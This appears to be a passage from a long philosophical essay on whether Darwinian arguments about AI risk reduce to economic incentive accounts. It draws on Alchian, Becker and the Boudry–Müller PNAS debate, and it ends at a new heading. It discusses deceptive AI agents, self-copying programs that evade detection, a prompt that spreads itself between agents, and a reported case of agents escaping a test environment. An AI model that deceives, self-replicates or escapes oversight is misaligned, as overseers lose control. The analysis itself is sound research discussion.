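# Do incentive explanations of AI risk fail once AI systems control their own spread?

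## The argument and its four premises

Developers build new artificial intelligence (AI) systems out of old ones, and companies run thousands of copies of those that earn money and retire those that do not. Some writers on AI risk regard this as natural selection and expect it to produce systems that preserve themselves, deceive others and gather power. Critics answer that people do the selecting. In their view, a dangerous system spreads because somebody gains by building, buying or running it, and economists already have the tools to describe that.

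The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If a harmful system spreads because it makes money for its owner, a large enough fine should stop it, but a fine on owners does little against a system that spreads regardless of what its owner wants, or that has no owner. So it matters whether the critics' answer holds for every AI system, or only for those that people still build, copy and run.

### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

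Most writers in this dispute take their definition of natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) quote his 1970 wording in *The Selfish Machine?*. It has three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). If the offspring of successful parents were no more like them than like unsuccessful individuals, each generation would start again from the same mix.

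Selection is a change in how common heritable variants are, caused by differences in how well they persist or get copied. This definition doesn't require genes or living things, or any particular reason why some variants do better than others. The reason can be a hard winter or a dog breeder's preference for floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich stress that both cases meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.

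Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI development meets all three conditions. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language account of the dispute, illustrates them with familiar products. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a lineage, a line of AI systems in which later ones inherit something (weights, prompts, memory or code) from earlier ones. The market keeps the strongest systems and drops the weak ones. Heredity is looser here than in biology. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of course slides, lists three ways it can happen: people copy a model, they modify it or reuse its architecture and training data in a new one, or one AI system learns from another's behaviour.

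The argument so far is largely uncontroversial, and Boudry does not dispute it. Hendrycks then adds two claims. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between armed forces weakens the precautions that would restrain it. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. For example, if a company has two equally useful systems, it is more likely to remove the one that is easy to switch off than the one so embedded in its daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. A system that only appears useful may also outlast a more honest rival if users cannot tell the difference. Hendrycks grants that evolution sometimes produces altruism,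 through kinship or the exchange of favours. He expects neither to protect humans, because they are not the kin of AI systems and would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves.

Human choices appear throughout this argument. One of Hendrycks's slides gives "Humans and the environment will select fitter models" as the reason the third condition holds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, "re-frames" competition between AI developers as a case of evolutionary dynamics. But an evolutionary account reached this way can presumably be restated in terms of competition between developers.

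### One deceptive agent, told twice

A *decider* is whoever decides whether an AI system is built, copied or kept running. An *incentive account* uses the deciders' payoffs to explain which AI systems spread. An *incentive restatement* retells a Darwinian argument about AI as an incentive account, with no appeal to natural selection.

In an invented case, insurance companies run 1,000 copies of AI sales agents. Of these, 900 are candid and explain what a policy excludes, while 100 are deceptive and mention exclusions only if the customer asks. The deceptive copies sell more, so the insurers run more of them. Each quarter, the number of deceptive copies grows by half, while the number of candid copies stays the same. After six quarters there are about 1,140 deceptive copies and still 900 candid ones, so most copies are deceptive. Lewontin's conditions all hold: the agents differ, the difference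 affects how many copies the insurers run, and new copies behave like their originals. A Darwinian would conclude that deception was the fitter trait.

Profit can explain the same spread without reference to fitness. A candid copy sells 100 policies a month and a deceptive one sells 120. Each policy brings the insurer $50, so a candid copy brings in $5,000 a month and a deceptive one $6,000. Complaints, refunds and fines cost the insurer $600 a month for each deceptive copy, so it still gains $400 a month for each copy it switches. Customers can compare prices and the agents' manners when they buy, but they learn about the exclusions only when they make a claim, perhaps years later, so they do not punish the insurer at the moment of sale. An insurer that stays with candid agents loses business to those that switch. Together, the insurers' decisions produce the figure of one and a half copies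 per quarter, which was assumed in the Darwinian account.

The second version restates the first in terms of incentives, and it is the better explanation in one respect, because it also predicts when the spread will stop. If a regulator raises the expected cost of deception above $1,000 a month per copy, the insurers will go back to candid agents. The harm to customers is the same in both versions, and a restated risk may be just as grave as the original. But the restatement removes the step from "natural selection" to a machine with a drive to survive, because the insurer's wish for profit is enough to explain why the deceptive agent spreads.

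Boudry and Friederich make the same point about dogs. Breeders' tastes explain the cocker spaniel's irresistible ears well enough, though it would not be strictly false to say that the dog's genes use those ears to manipulate breeders into copying the genes. Boudry and Friederich think that talk of selfish replicators explains something "mainly when there is no other intentional agent doing the selecting".

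Hendrycks replies that people who are nominally in control often have no real choice, since competitors will overtake them if they hold back. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and is willing to count nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He is right about competitors, but this does not block the restatement, because an insurer that must copy its rivals or go bankrupt has a very strong incentive to copy them. Hendrycks shows that the deciders may have little room for choice, which an incentive account can accommodate. To block the restatement, he would need to show that there are no deciders.

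### Cowen's reply and its time limit

The economist Tyler Cowen gave an early version of the incentive reply in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen's main complaint was that Hendrycks had jumped to such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. Cowen named two simple ideas that any such model should include.

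One is that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen noted that they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few of them seek out ruthless assistants. This is itself an incentive explanation, in which users decide which systems spread. It is only partly reassuring, because a flattering or deceptive system can also please its users, as the insurance agents did. Cowen conceded that it is "perhaps unclear" what pleasing people would mean over time.

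Cowen's other idea is that people can write contracts for AI systems, much as they do for employees. Economists call the person who pays for work he cannot fully observe the principal, and the one who does the work the agent. The principal can tie pay to results, which gives the agent a reason to work hard. But results also depend on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want protection from bad luck, which weakens that incentive. An agent indifferent to risk needs no such protection, so the principal may get as much out of him as if he had watched the whole time. Cowen concluded that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, people can perhaps get the best possible result from them. If the systems are averse to risk, they will shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work in many cases. If they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which fits his idea that people reproduce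 what pleases them.

Cowen hedged both ideas. People will reproduce the systems that please them "at least in the early days of AIs", and they can write contracts "at least for some while into the evolutionary process". He did not say what would end the early days, but his reasoning suggests an answer. Both ideas assume a human who can withhold something the AI system needs to spread, whether a recommendation, a payment or further investment. A system that could get these things elsewhere would be hard to hold to a contract, and its spread would not depend on pleasing anyone.

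*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains a model of the kind Cowen asked for, and its results are consistent with his view. In the model, AI systems' behaviour affects human population growth, and human responses affect how fast the AI systems reproduce. AI systems that share a technology may all fail together, and people may then prefer to restore the ones that had benefited them. Helpful lineages therefore recover better and can win in the long run, even though helping humans slows their reproduction at first. This advantage can vanish if AI becomes more autonomous, if AI systems become too numerous for limited human support to make a difference, or if people no longer have a reason to target their support. These results follow from the model's assumptions and have not been observed. They suggest that Cowen's "early days" end not on a particular date but when AI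 systems no longer depend on people who can tell which ones deserve support.

### The argument in four premises

One can now state the proposed limit to the incentive reply as an argument.

1. An incentive account explains the spread of AI systems by the payoffs of their deciders.
2. Today the deciders are human.
3. An AI system that funds itself, copies itself or wins patrons would spread without a human decision, or with a human decision that it has shaped.
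4. Where nobody decides, selection accounts for what spreads.

The conclusion is that no analysis of human incentives captures the spread of such systems.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed so far sets it out in these steps. The closest published source is Boudry and Friederich's conditional conclusion. They reject Hendrycks's case as it applies to AI under human control, but agree with him that superintelligent AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another in a truly Darwinian way. Boudry repeated the point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologist Müller with Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios,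 in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

The reconstruction goes further than Boudry and Friederich in two ways. First, they were concerned with which traits AI systems would evolve and how dangerous these would be, whereas the four premises concern which kind of explanation works. An AI system could be harmless even if no incentive explanation applied to it. Second, they require a source of variation as well as unsupervised reproduction before they speak of natural selection, and they mention that most computer viruses spread without mutating. A program that makes only perfect copies of itself may multiply rapidly, but selection has no variants to act on.

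Each premise has a weak point. Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it leaves open what counts as a decider. Economists sometimes use selection to explain which firms survive, without assuming that anyone calculated correctly. If a decider need not be human, an incentive account may cover more cases than the argument allows. The next section examines whether an incentive account needs a human decider.

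Premise 2, that humans currently decide which systems spread, looks like the safest of the four. People decided which models to develop and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, as Boudry and Friederich pointed out in 2024. But people can decide which systems spread without intending, or even noticing, the traits that spread with them. In the insurers' case, the market could fill with deceptive agents without any insurer wanting that. The section on human selection that no human fully intends covers how much of the Darwinian worry still applies in such cases.

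Premise 3 covers three kinds of system, each discussed in its own section. A self-funding AI pays its running costs from money it earns and controls, though it still needs someone willing to sell it computing power. A self-copying AI starts further working copies of itself without a human decision for each copy, so it fits the premise best. A patron-seeking AI persists or spreads because its behaviour leads humans to maintain, fund or copy it. Humans still make decisions at every step in this case, and the premise relies on the claim that the system has shaped those decisions. Shaping them must mean more than pleasing patrons, because cocker spaniels please their owners and are still subject to human selection.

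Premise 4 is about cases where *nobody* decides, but premise 3 establishes at most that no *human* decides, which leaves open the possibility that AI systems do. Boudry and Friederich think it is perhaps even plausible that advanced AI systems would plan their own evolution, and they see no reason why this should be any blinder than selective breeding by humans. If they are right, the argument as it stands has a gap, which the section on AI systems that choose other AI systems discusses.

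Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to systems that spread without human decisions. A person may have released a system's first copy, and other people may be able to cut off its electricity. The section on the threshold covers how much human control would have to be lost before human incentives stopped explaining the outcome, and how close present systems are to that point.

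## Whether an incentive account needs a human decider

The insurers in the earlier example switched to a deceptive agent because they saw that it left them $400 a month better off than a candid one. That is an incentive in the psychological sense, in which somebody sees a payoff and acts on it. Economists also use the word in a structural sense, for a situation that rewards some behaviour regardless of who or what shows it and whether anybody notices the reward. Premise 1 is about the payoffs of deciders, which suits the psychological sense. But if the structural sense is enough for an explanation, an incentive account could still apply after humans stop making the decisions.

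The insurers' case works just as well if no insurer compares candid agents with deceptive ones. Suppose each insurer picks one kind by drawing lots and never revisits the choice. A copy costs $5,000 a month to run, and a candid copy earns just enough to cover that. A deceptive copy leaves $400 a month after complaints and fines, or $1,200 a quarter, and a standing order spends all of it on new copies at $2,400 each. The number of deceptive copies therefore grows by half each quarter, as before. The same remedy also works, because once deception costs more than $1,000 a month per copy, the deceptive copies run at a loss and the insurers that own them go out of business. Nobody in this version has to weigh the options, and a simple program could draw the lots and place the orders.

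### Profits without profit-seekers

Economists had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Their textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that real managers don't. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian accepted the objection and strengthened it. He argued that a manager who cannot foresee the future faces a spread of possible outcomes for each action. If one action has the higher average profit and the other has the narrower spread, there is no answer to which one "maximises profit".

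Alchian explained the behaviour of firms by selection rather than by managers' efforts to maximise profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be a day later, though none of them planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes without any traveller changing his mind.

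Alchian's example about wages is closer to real policy. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour, which is the textbook result. Alchian concluded that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary". He did not deny that people have motives, but he thought economists could predict a good deal without knowing them.

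Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, applied the same idea more boldly. He wrote that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf had tried to get as much sunlight as it could. Economists may likewise treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that fall far short of doing so tend not to last. This argument is a good defence of a prediction but a weaker defence of an explanation, since the leaves' positions result from how plants grow in light and shade. The difference matters for AI because a remedy has to act on whatever causes the spread. A warning can change the behaviour of a manager who reads it, but it has no effect on a process that, like leaf growth, involves no decision-maker.

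### Random buyers and random traders

Gary Becker went further than either of them in a 1962 paper, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, where he let consumers choose at random. Suppose a shopper has $40 for onions and other groceries and spends a random share of it on onions, half on average. At $2 a kilo she buys 10 kilos on average, and at $4 she buys 5. Her demand falls as the price rises, although she has no preferences. Becker's proof assumed that every affordable basket was equally likely. Richard Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. If the average share is *a*, income is *I* and the price is *p*, then average demand is *aI/p*, which falls as *p* rises for any *a* strictly between 0 and 1. The proof still assumes that the share does not depend on the price.

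Becker also allowed for households that keep buying the same things out of habit. According to Ricottone's notes on *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, such a household changes its purchases only when it can no longer afford them. A price rise makes that more likely, so total demand across many households still falls. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018) concluded that institutions produce this result by stopping people from spending more than they have, and that how anyone decides hardly matters, a conclusion Becker would have disliked. With different institutions, the same random shoppers would produce a different economics.

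A structural incentive can work without selection, as it does in the onion example. Nobody goes bankrupt and no shopper passes on her habits, so Lewontin's conditions for selection are not met. The limit on what shoppers can buy is enough to produce the result. Structural explanations therefore come in at least two kinds, one that works through constraints and one that works through a filter such as Alchian's.

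Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but William Sundstrom (2014), in *Gary Becker, RIP*, warned against reading too much into this. Even if shoppers choose at random, constraints produce a demand curve of the right shape. However, the shoppers don't get the goods they would most like to have, so the market is not efficient in the usual sense. The economist Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker had not got rid of rationality at all. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts Kirzner's point that Becker's consumers take prices as given. If onions go unsold, somebody still has to notice and lower the price.

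Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested the idea in a full market with prices. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes the set-up. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, traded an unnamed good. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to him, and each seller knew what a unit cost her. Anyone could call out a price at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an offer. The traders were business students in some markets and programs in others. The programs called out random whole numbers from 1 to 200, with no memory and no strategy. Some were "constrained", meaning they could not make a bid or offer that would lose them money, while "unconstrained" ones could.

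Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders actually made. Across five patterns of supply and demand, the students and the constrained programs both came close to 99 percent, while the unconstrained programs reached about 90 percent at best. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such a market depends largely on its structure and little on the traders' motives or intelligence.

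Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, think this gets the result backwards. Gode and Sunder called their rule a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money he does not have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to him, because nobody else knows that value. Refusing every losing deal is a simple kind of rationality, and Gode and Sunder had programmed it into their traders. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that these traders improve their position without maximising anything. Their prices also did not settle down as people's do. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs, 1.70 for human traders and 1.74 for programs that learned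 from earlier bids. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price can differ from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric.

Gjerstad and Shachat seem right to me, and their objection also applies to AI. A cloud company can refuse to run a program that doesn't pay its bill, without knowing anything else about the program. It could still do so if no human made the program's decisions. But no cloud company checks whether a program's purchases are worthwhile for the program. If AI systems with no human owner are to avoid deals that leave them worse off, either something in the systems must reject such deals, or the systems that accept them must run out of money and stop.

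### When success turns into spread

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory works best where people have little room to choose. It explains firms in a competitive market better than shoppers, and political parties better than voters. A firm that ignores profit goes out of business, so we can infer its interests from its position in the market without knowing anyone's psychology. A shopper can buy an ugly lamp without being ruined, so explaining the purchase requires knowing something about her taste. On this view, a structural account works well for the insurers and poorly for a lonely man who keeps a chatbot running because he is fond of it.

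Competition alone is not enough for the filter to work, because a firm's way of doing things also has to last. This is Lewontin's heredity condition again. Sidney Winter, an economist who later helped found evolutionary economics, raised the main objection in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Alchian and Friedman had described a filter but said too little about what passes through it. If a firm hits on the right policy by luck this year and draws a new one at random next year, we can't learn anything about next year's firms from its success. Alchian's answer was imitation, which he called the economic counterpart of genetic heredity. Firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common. Winter replied that if a firm succeeded by accident, neither its owner nor its rivals may know what to copy.

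AI systems meet this condition far more easily than firms do. A rival imitating a successful insurer has to guess which of its practices mattered, but copying a model's weights reproduces all of its behavior, even if nobody understands why the model did well.

Winter's other condition concerns growth. Profitable firms must expand, or their ways will not become more common. In the version of the insurers' case with the standing order, I let every insurer spend its whole surplus on new copies. If it spends only a share *s* of a quarterly surplus *π*, and a new copy costs *K*, then one copy this quarter becomes

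1 + *sπ/K*

copies next quarter. Suppose the deceptive insurers now pay most of their surplus to shareholders and reinvest a tenth. Their $1,200 a quarter gives 1 + 120/2,400, or 1.05. A thrifty candid insurer that clears only $300 a quarter but reinvests all of it gets 1.125. Starting from 100 copies each, there are about 180 deceptive copies and 411 candid ones after three years. Deception is still four times as profitable, yet candour spreads faster.

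### The decider's payoff and the growth factor

The *growth factor* determined the outcome. It is the average number of instances that one instance leaves in the next period, counting itself if it survives. It is measured in copies, whereas a decider's payoff is measured in money or whatever else the decider cares about. Human payoffs can explain the spread of AI systems because people usually run more copies of the systems that give them higher payoffs. In the original insurers' case, the deceptive agents have both the higher payoff and the higher growth factor (1.5 against 1), and a large enough fine lowers both.

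Copies that are worth less to their users can also spread faster. In another invented case, 1,000 copies of a file-sorting program run on office computers. 900 are useful, and each saves an office $300 a month. Each of the other 100 does no useful work, wastes $50 a month in computing time, and occasionally starts a copy of itself on a neighbouring machine. In an average month, 95 percent of the useful copies stay in service and nobody installs new ones, so their monthly growth factor is 0.95. Of the useless copies, 90 percent survive the month and each starts 0.3 new copies on average, so their growth factor is 1.2. After a year there are about 490 useful copies and 890 useless ones, the reverse of what a ranking by value to the offices would have predicted.

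A defender of incentive accounts can fairly reply that the offices have a reason to tolerate the useless program. Perhaps a search costs $80 a month per machine and would save only $50, so it is rational to do nothing. If a cheap scanner brings the cost down to $30, the offices will search, the survival rate may fall from 90 to 60 percent, and the growth factor will then drop to 0.9. A government that wants to stop the spread would do well to know this. But the offices' incentives explain only the survival part of the growth factor, where the useful program is ahead, as human payoffs would suggest. The useless program grows faster overall because it makes 0.3 new copies a month, which nobody's payoff explains.

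In the structural sense, the useless program does have an incentive to copy itself. But its only "payoff" is more copies, which is just the growth factor, so saying it has this incentive means only that programs which copy themselves become more common. I think a structural incentive account of this part of the story is the same as an account of selection.

Becker's *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976) defends a very wide use of economic vocabulary. Deciders need not be conscious of maximising anything, and when somebody passes up an apparent profit, the economist should assume a hidden cost. Becker admitted that this comes close to a tautology, and thought the test was whether it led to useful predictions. The same test applies to growth factors. The claim that the systems with the highest growth factor will spread is informative only if one can estimate the factor beforehand,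 for example from the price of computing power and the chance of detection, rather than infer it from which systems spread.

The two senses of "incentive" also lead to different predictions. Suppose a regulator announces in January that deception will cost insurers $2,000 a month per copy from July. Insurers who compare payoffs will start to switch in the spring. Insurers who drew lots and left a standing order will keep adding deceptive copies until the end of June and go bankrupt afterwards. A decider can also use a forecast to pick an option that nobody has tried, while a selection process can only sort options that already exist. Alchian wrote that the actions firms have actually tried are what count, since success is selected from those and not from some set of perfect actions. So a threat or a promise can influence deciders in a way that it cannot influence a selection process alone,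 even where both eventually produce the same result.

Premise 1 therefore has to use "incentive" in the psychological sense to support the proposed limit on incentive accounts. In the structural sense, such accounts apply to everything that spreads, because it all has a growth factor, so the limit disappears by definition. Critics of Hendrycks would gain little from that result, because nobody can fine, persuade or outbid a growth factor. But the decider in Premise 1 need not be human. An AI system that compares options and acts on the comparison would also be a decider in the psychological sense. This possibility belongs with the case of AI systems that choose other AI systems.

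### When a lineage can have a goal

Biologists face a similar question when they say that a plant "wants" light. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when such talk is legitimate and distinguishes two forms of it. One treats an evolved organism as an agent with a goal, such as survival or reproduction. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent, a Mother Nature who picks the best design. Okasha is much more sympathetic to the first, but he requires the organism to have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work towards a single overall goal. Mostly they do, because an animal's genes usually reach the next generation by the same route, through the animal's offspring. But some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm even though they reduce its fertility. The more an animal contains such genes with conflicting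 effects, the less it can be said to pursue a single goal.

An AI agent may consist of a model's weights, a written prompt and a stored memory. If every new copy includes all three, they spread or die out together, and Okasha's condition could be met. But suppose the prompt contains a passage instructing any model that reads it to paste the passage into its messages to other agents. The passage can now spread without the weights. It may even spread successfully while getting each agent shut down for sending junk, provided it has already been copied to other agents. It then makes little sense to ask what "the agent" has an incentive to do, because the passage and the weights have separate growth factors.

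The condition also concerns evolved traits, which limits how soon we can speak of goals. If the useless file-sorter copies itself because a programmer made a mistake last month, the copying is an accident. We would expect an agent bent on reproduction to have other traits that serve that end, such as hiding from the scanner or making backups, but we have no reason yet to expect them in the file-sorter. They could evolve if copies varied and the better hiders lasted longer. The growth factor of 1.2 applies from the first month, even before any such traits evolve.

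## Human selection that no human fully intends

According to Premise 2, humans decide today which systems spread, but they can decide this without choosing every trait that spreads with those systems. Animal and plant breeding has produced examples of this for thousands of years.

### Breeding on purpose and by accident

In the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished two ways in which breeders change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder has a result in mind, such as a pigeon with a larger tail, and mates the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without planning to, by keeping their best animals and neglecting the rest. Darwin gave the example of two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners, Buckley and Burgess, had both bred from the same original stock for over fifty years without crossing it with other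 stock. The flocks came to look like different varieties, though neither man had wanted this or could have expected it.

AI developers select both methodically and unconsciously. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for weapon designs is selecting methodically. If the company then releases whichever version users rate highest, and that version happens to flatter them, it has unconsciously selected for flattery.

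As Boudry and Friederich report, a population is usually considered domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Animals that escape and regain that control go feral. By this standard the house cat is only half domesticated, because most cats roam and choose their own mates. Owners often have no say in which kittens are born, though they feed the cat, pay the vet and decide which kittens to keep.

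Control over AI can be split in the same way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that write their own successors. Humans control the computers, so they decide which proposed programs to run, but not which programs get proposed. In the model's notation, humans set the fitness function *f* but not the transition matrix **Q**, which describes how one program leads to another. These programs count as domesticated, since none of them runs without human consent. But if every candidate shares some trait, humans cannot remove it by choosing among them.

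Some biologists think human control is the wrong test for domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. As National Geographic noted in its account of their work, humans often do not control domestic populations such as rampant blackberries and feral hogs. Two of the biologists, Lord and Karlsson, avoid the word "domesticated" because it suggests that humans acted on purpose. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants go feral, attributes domestication both to deliberate selection and to the unintended effects of human propagation.

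Boudry and Friederich's definition is still more useful here because premise 2 is about who decides on copying. But the biologists' objection is a good warning against assuming that control implies intention.

### More and less Darwinian

Lewontin's conditions give only a yes-or-no answer, so in 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed "Darwinian spaces", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, so that a population can improve step by step. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Empires are a marginal case, because some grow at the expense of others without clearly having offspring.

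Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be far from the typical Darwinian case. Animals inherit from a few parents and mostly change in small steps. Engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once and borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix. They think this weakens natural selection.

Recent experiments suggest that this depends on how the borrowing works. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applied population genetics to AI models that learn from one another or that developers merge. Training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents. Fleeming Jenkin raised the same problem against Darwin in the 1860s. If offspring are the average of their parents, a rare improvement is halved in each generation and soon disappears. But when Gilestro combined models so that each parent kept its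 strongest contribution, the benefit remained, and merged language models outperformed each of their parents. Descent from several parents can therefore help selection, as sex does in animals.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can direct variation by designing new variants, and they can direct selection by choosing which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more important. Even if puppies vary at random, a breeder who keeps only the gentle ones will end up with gentle dogs.

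On this basis they accuse Hendrycks of switching between two definitions. He starts from Lewontin's minimal one, but his prediction of selfishness depends on selection being blind, as it is in the wild. Wild animals that protect themselves and grab resources usually leave more offspring, but people may not breed a dog that bites its owner.

### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated because people control its reproduction. This holds even when developers use genetic algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions automatically, because people still start and stop the process. They also expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

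Boudry and Friederich do not think competition between companies has to undo this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and therefore far more ways to go wrong.

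They also don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People bred the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes attacks its own owner. If an army selects AI systems for their ability to kill, those systems are domesticated too. The danger then comes from what the army wants, which an incentive account can explain.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeding differs from evolution in the wild. They consider a catastrophe less likely in the breeder scenario, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Their model for the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a program from more than thirty years ago in which small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Nobody defined success for these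 programs. Some evolved into parasites that exploited their neighbours to copy themselves, and the neighbours evolved resistance.

The biologists think some current methods are becoming more like Tierra. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite a coding agent and tests whether the new version is better. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that humans chose the coding tests and so still decide what counts as success. He condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, and Müller and his co-authors replied in July. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, added that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds.

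Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors wrote, "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." They added that later stages of selection can reverse earlier ones. A developer may select for docility, then a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

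Boudry replies that many breeders are still breeders. No central programme produced medieval crops or dog breeds. Thousands of people did, often unconsciously, and since their tastes differed they produced many kinds of dog. He expects varied tastes to have the same effect on AI, which makes it less likely that all systems will become selfish. As for the criminal, he breeds AI for his own purposes. Cigarette companies made their products more addictive in order to make money, and nobody needs a theory of selfish tobacco to explain that. (Whether a pleasing trait can manipulate the people who choose it is a question for the discussion of patron-seeking AI.)

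Boudry is right about the cigarettes, and the number of people choosing does not matter in itself, since economists routinely explain markets with millions of buyers. But people's choices produce varied traits only where their tastes differ. Dog breeders disagreed about size, coat and temperament, yet nearly all kept dogs that tolerated people. Suppose the users of open models want very different things, but none can check a long technical answer. They will all favour models whose answers look right, and may spread the same fault without any central plan.

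An illustration in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI development with cattle breeding. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control over AI. Boudry responds that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

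This is a good reply to a claim about what AI systems want, but the objection was about what they can do. A chess computer's skill is useless away from the board, whereas a system that can write software and find weaknesses in computer networks has skills that also work against its operators' security. In a comment on Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, one reader cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader argued that such a system needs no malice, only great competence at its task.

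Müller and his co-authors therefore have the stronger argument, but it does not weaken an incentive account. Developers want capable systems because customers pay for them. Weaker control is a drawback that developers accept, underestimate or leave others to deal with.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will inevitably evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a system performing 10 million tasks a day would still fail about 3,000 times daily.

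Boudry concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk". He adds that all breeding was like this until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already mentioned that breeding can go wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again in some varieties of potato and made them poisonous. But farmers can stop planting a poisonous potato once somebody falls ill, whereas a trait that spreads because nobody notices it is harder to deal with.

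Müller and his co-authors say that AI systems already show deceptive abilities that make it harder to tell which ones are safe. Boudry attributes most of this to imitation, because language models learn from stories about liars and continue such stories when a prompt encourages it. He says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers retrain the systems they catch deceiving. He and Friederich had similarly argued in 2024 that each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting the designers to select against it, and they knew of no good reason to expect that.

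The biologists reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans whether it evolved or came from training, and that this could help the systems replicate. They also cite experiments on self-copying, which belong under the topic of self-copying AI. Much of the remaining disagreement is about precaution. The biologists want regulation before the danger is certain, while Boudry says the same principle did great harm when governments applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. But the biologists do not explain how deception could build up while people were trying to remove it, and the history of farming provides that explanation.

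### Rye that looks like wheat

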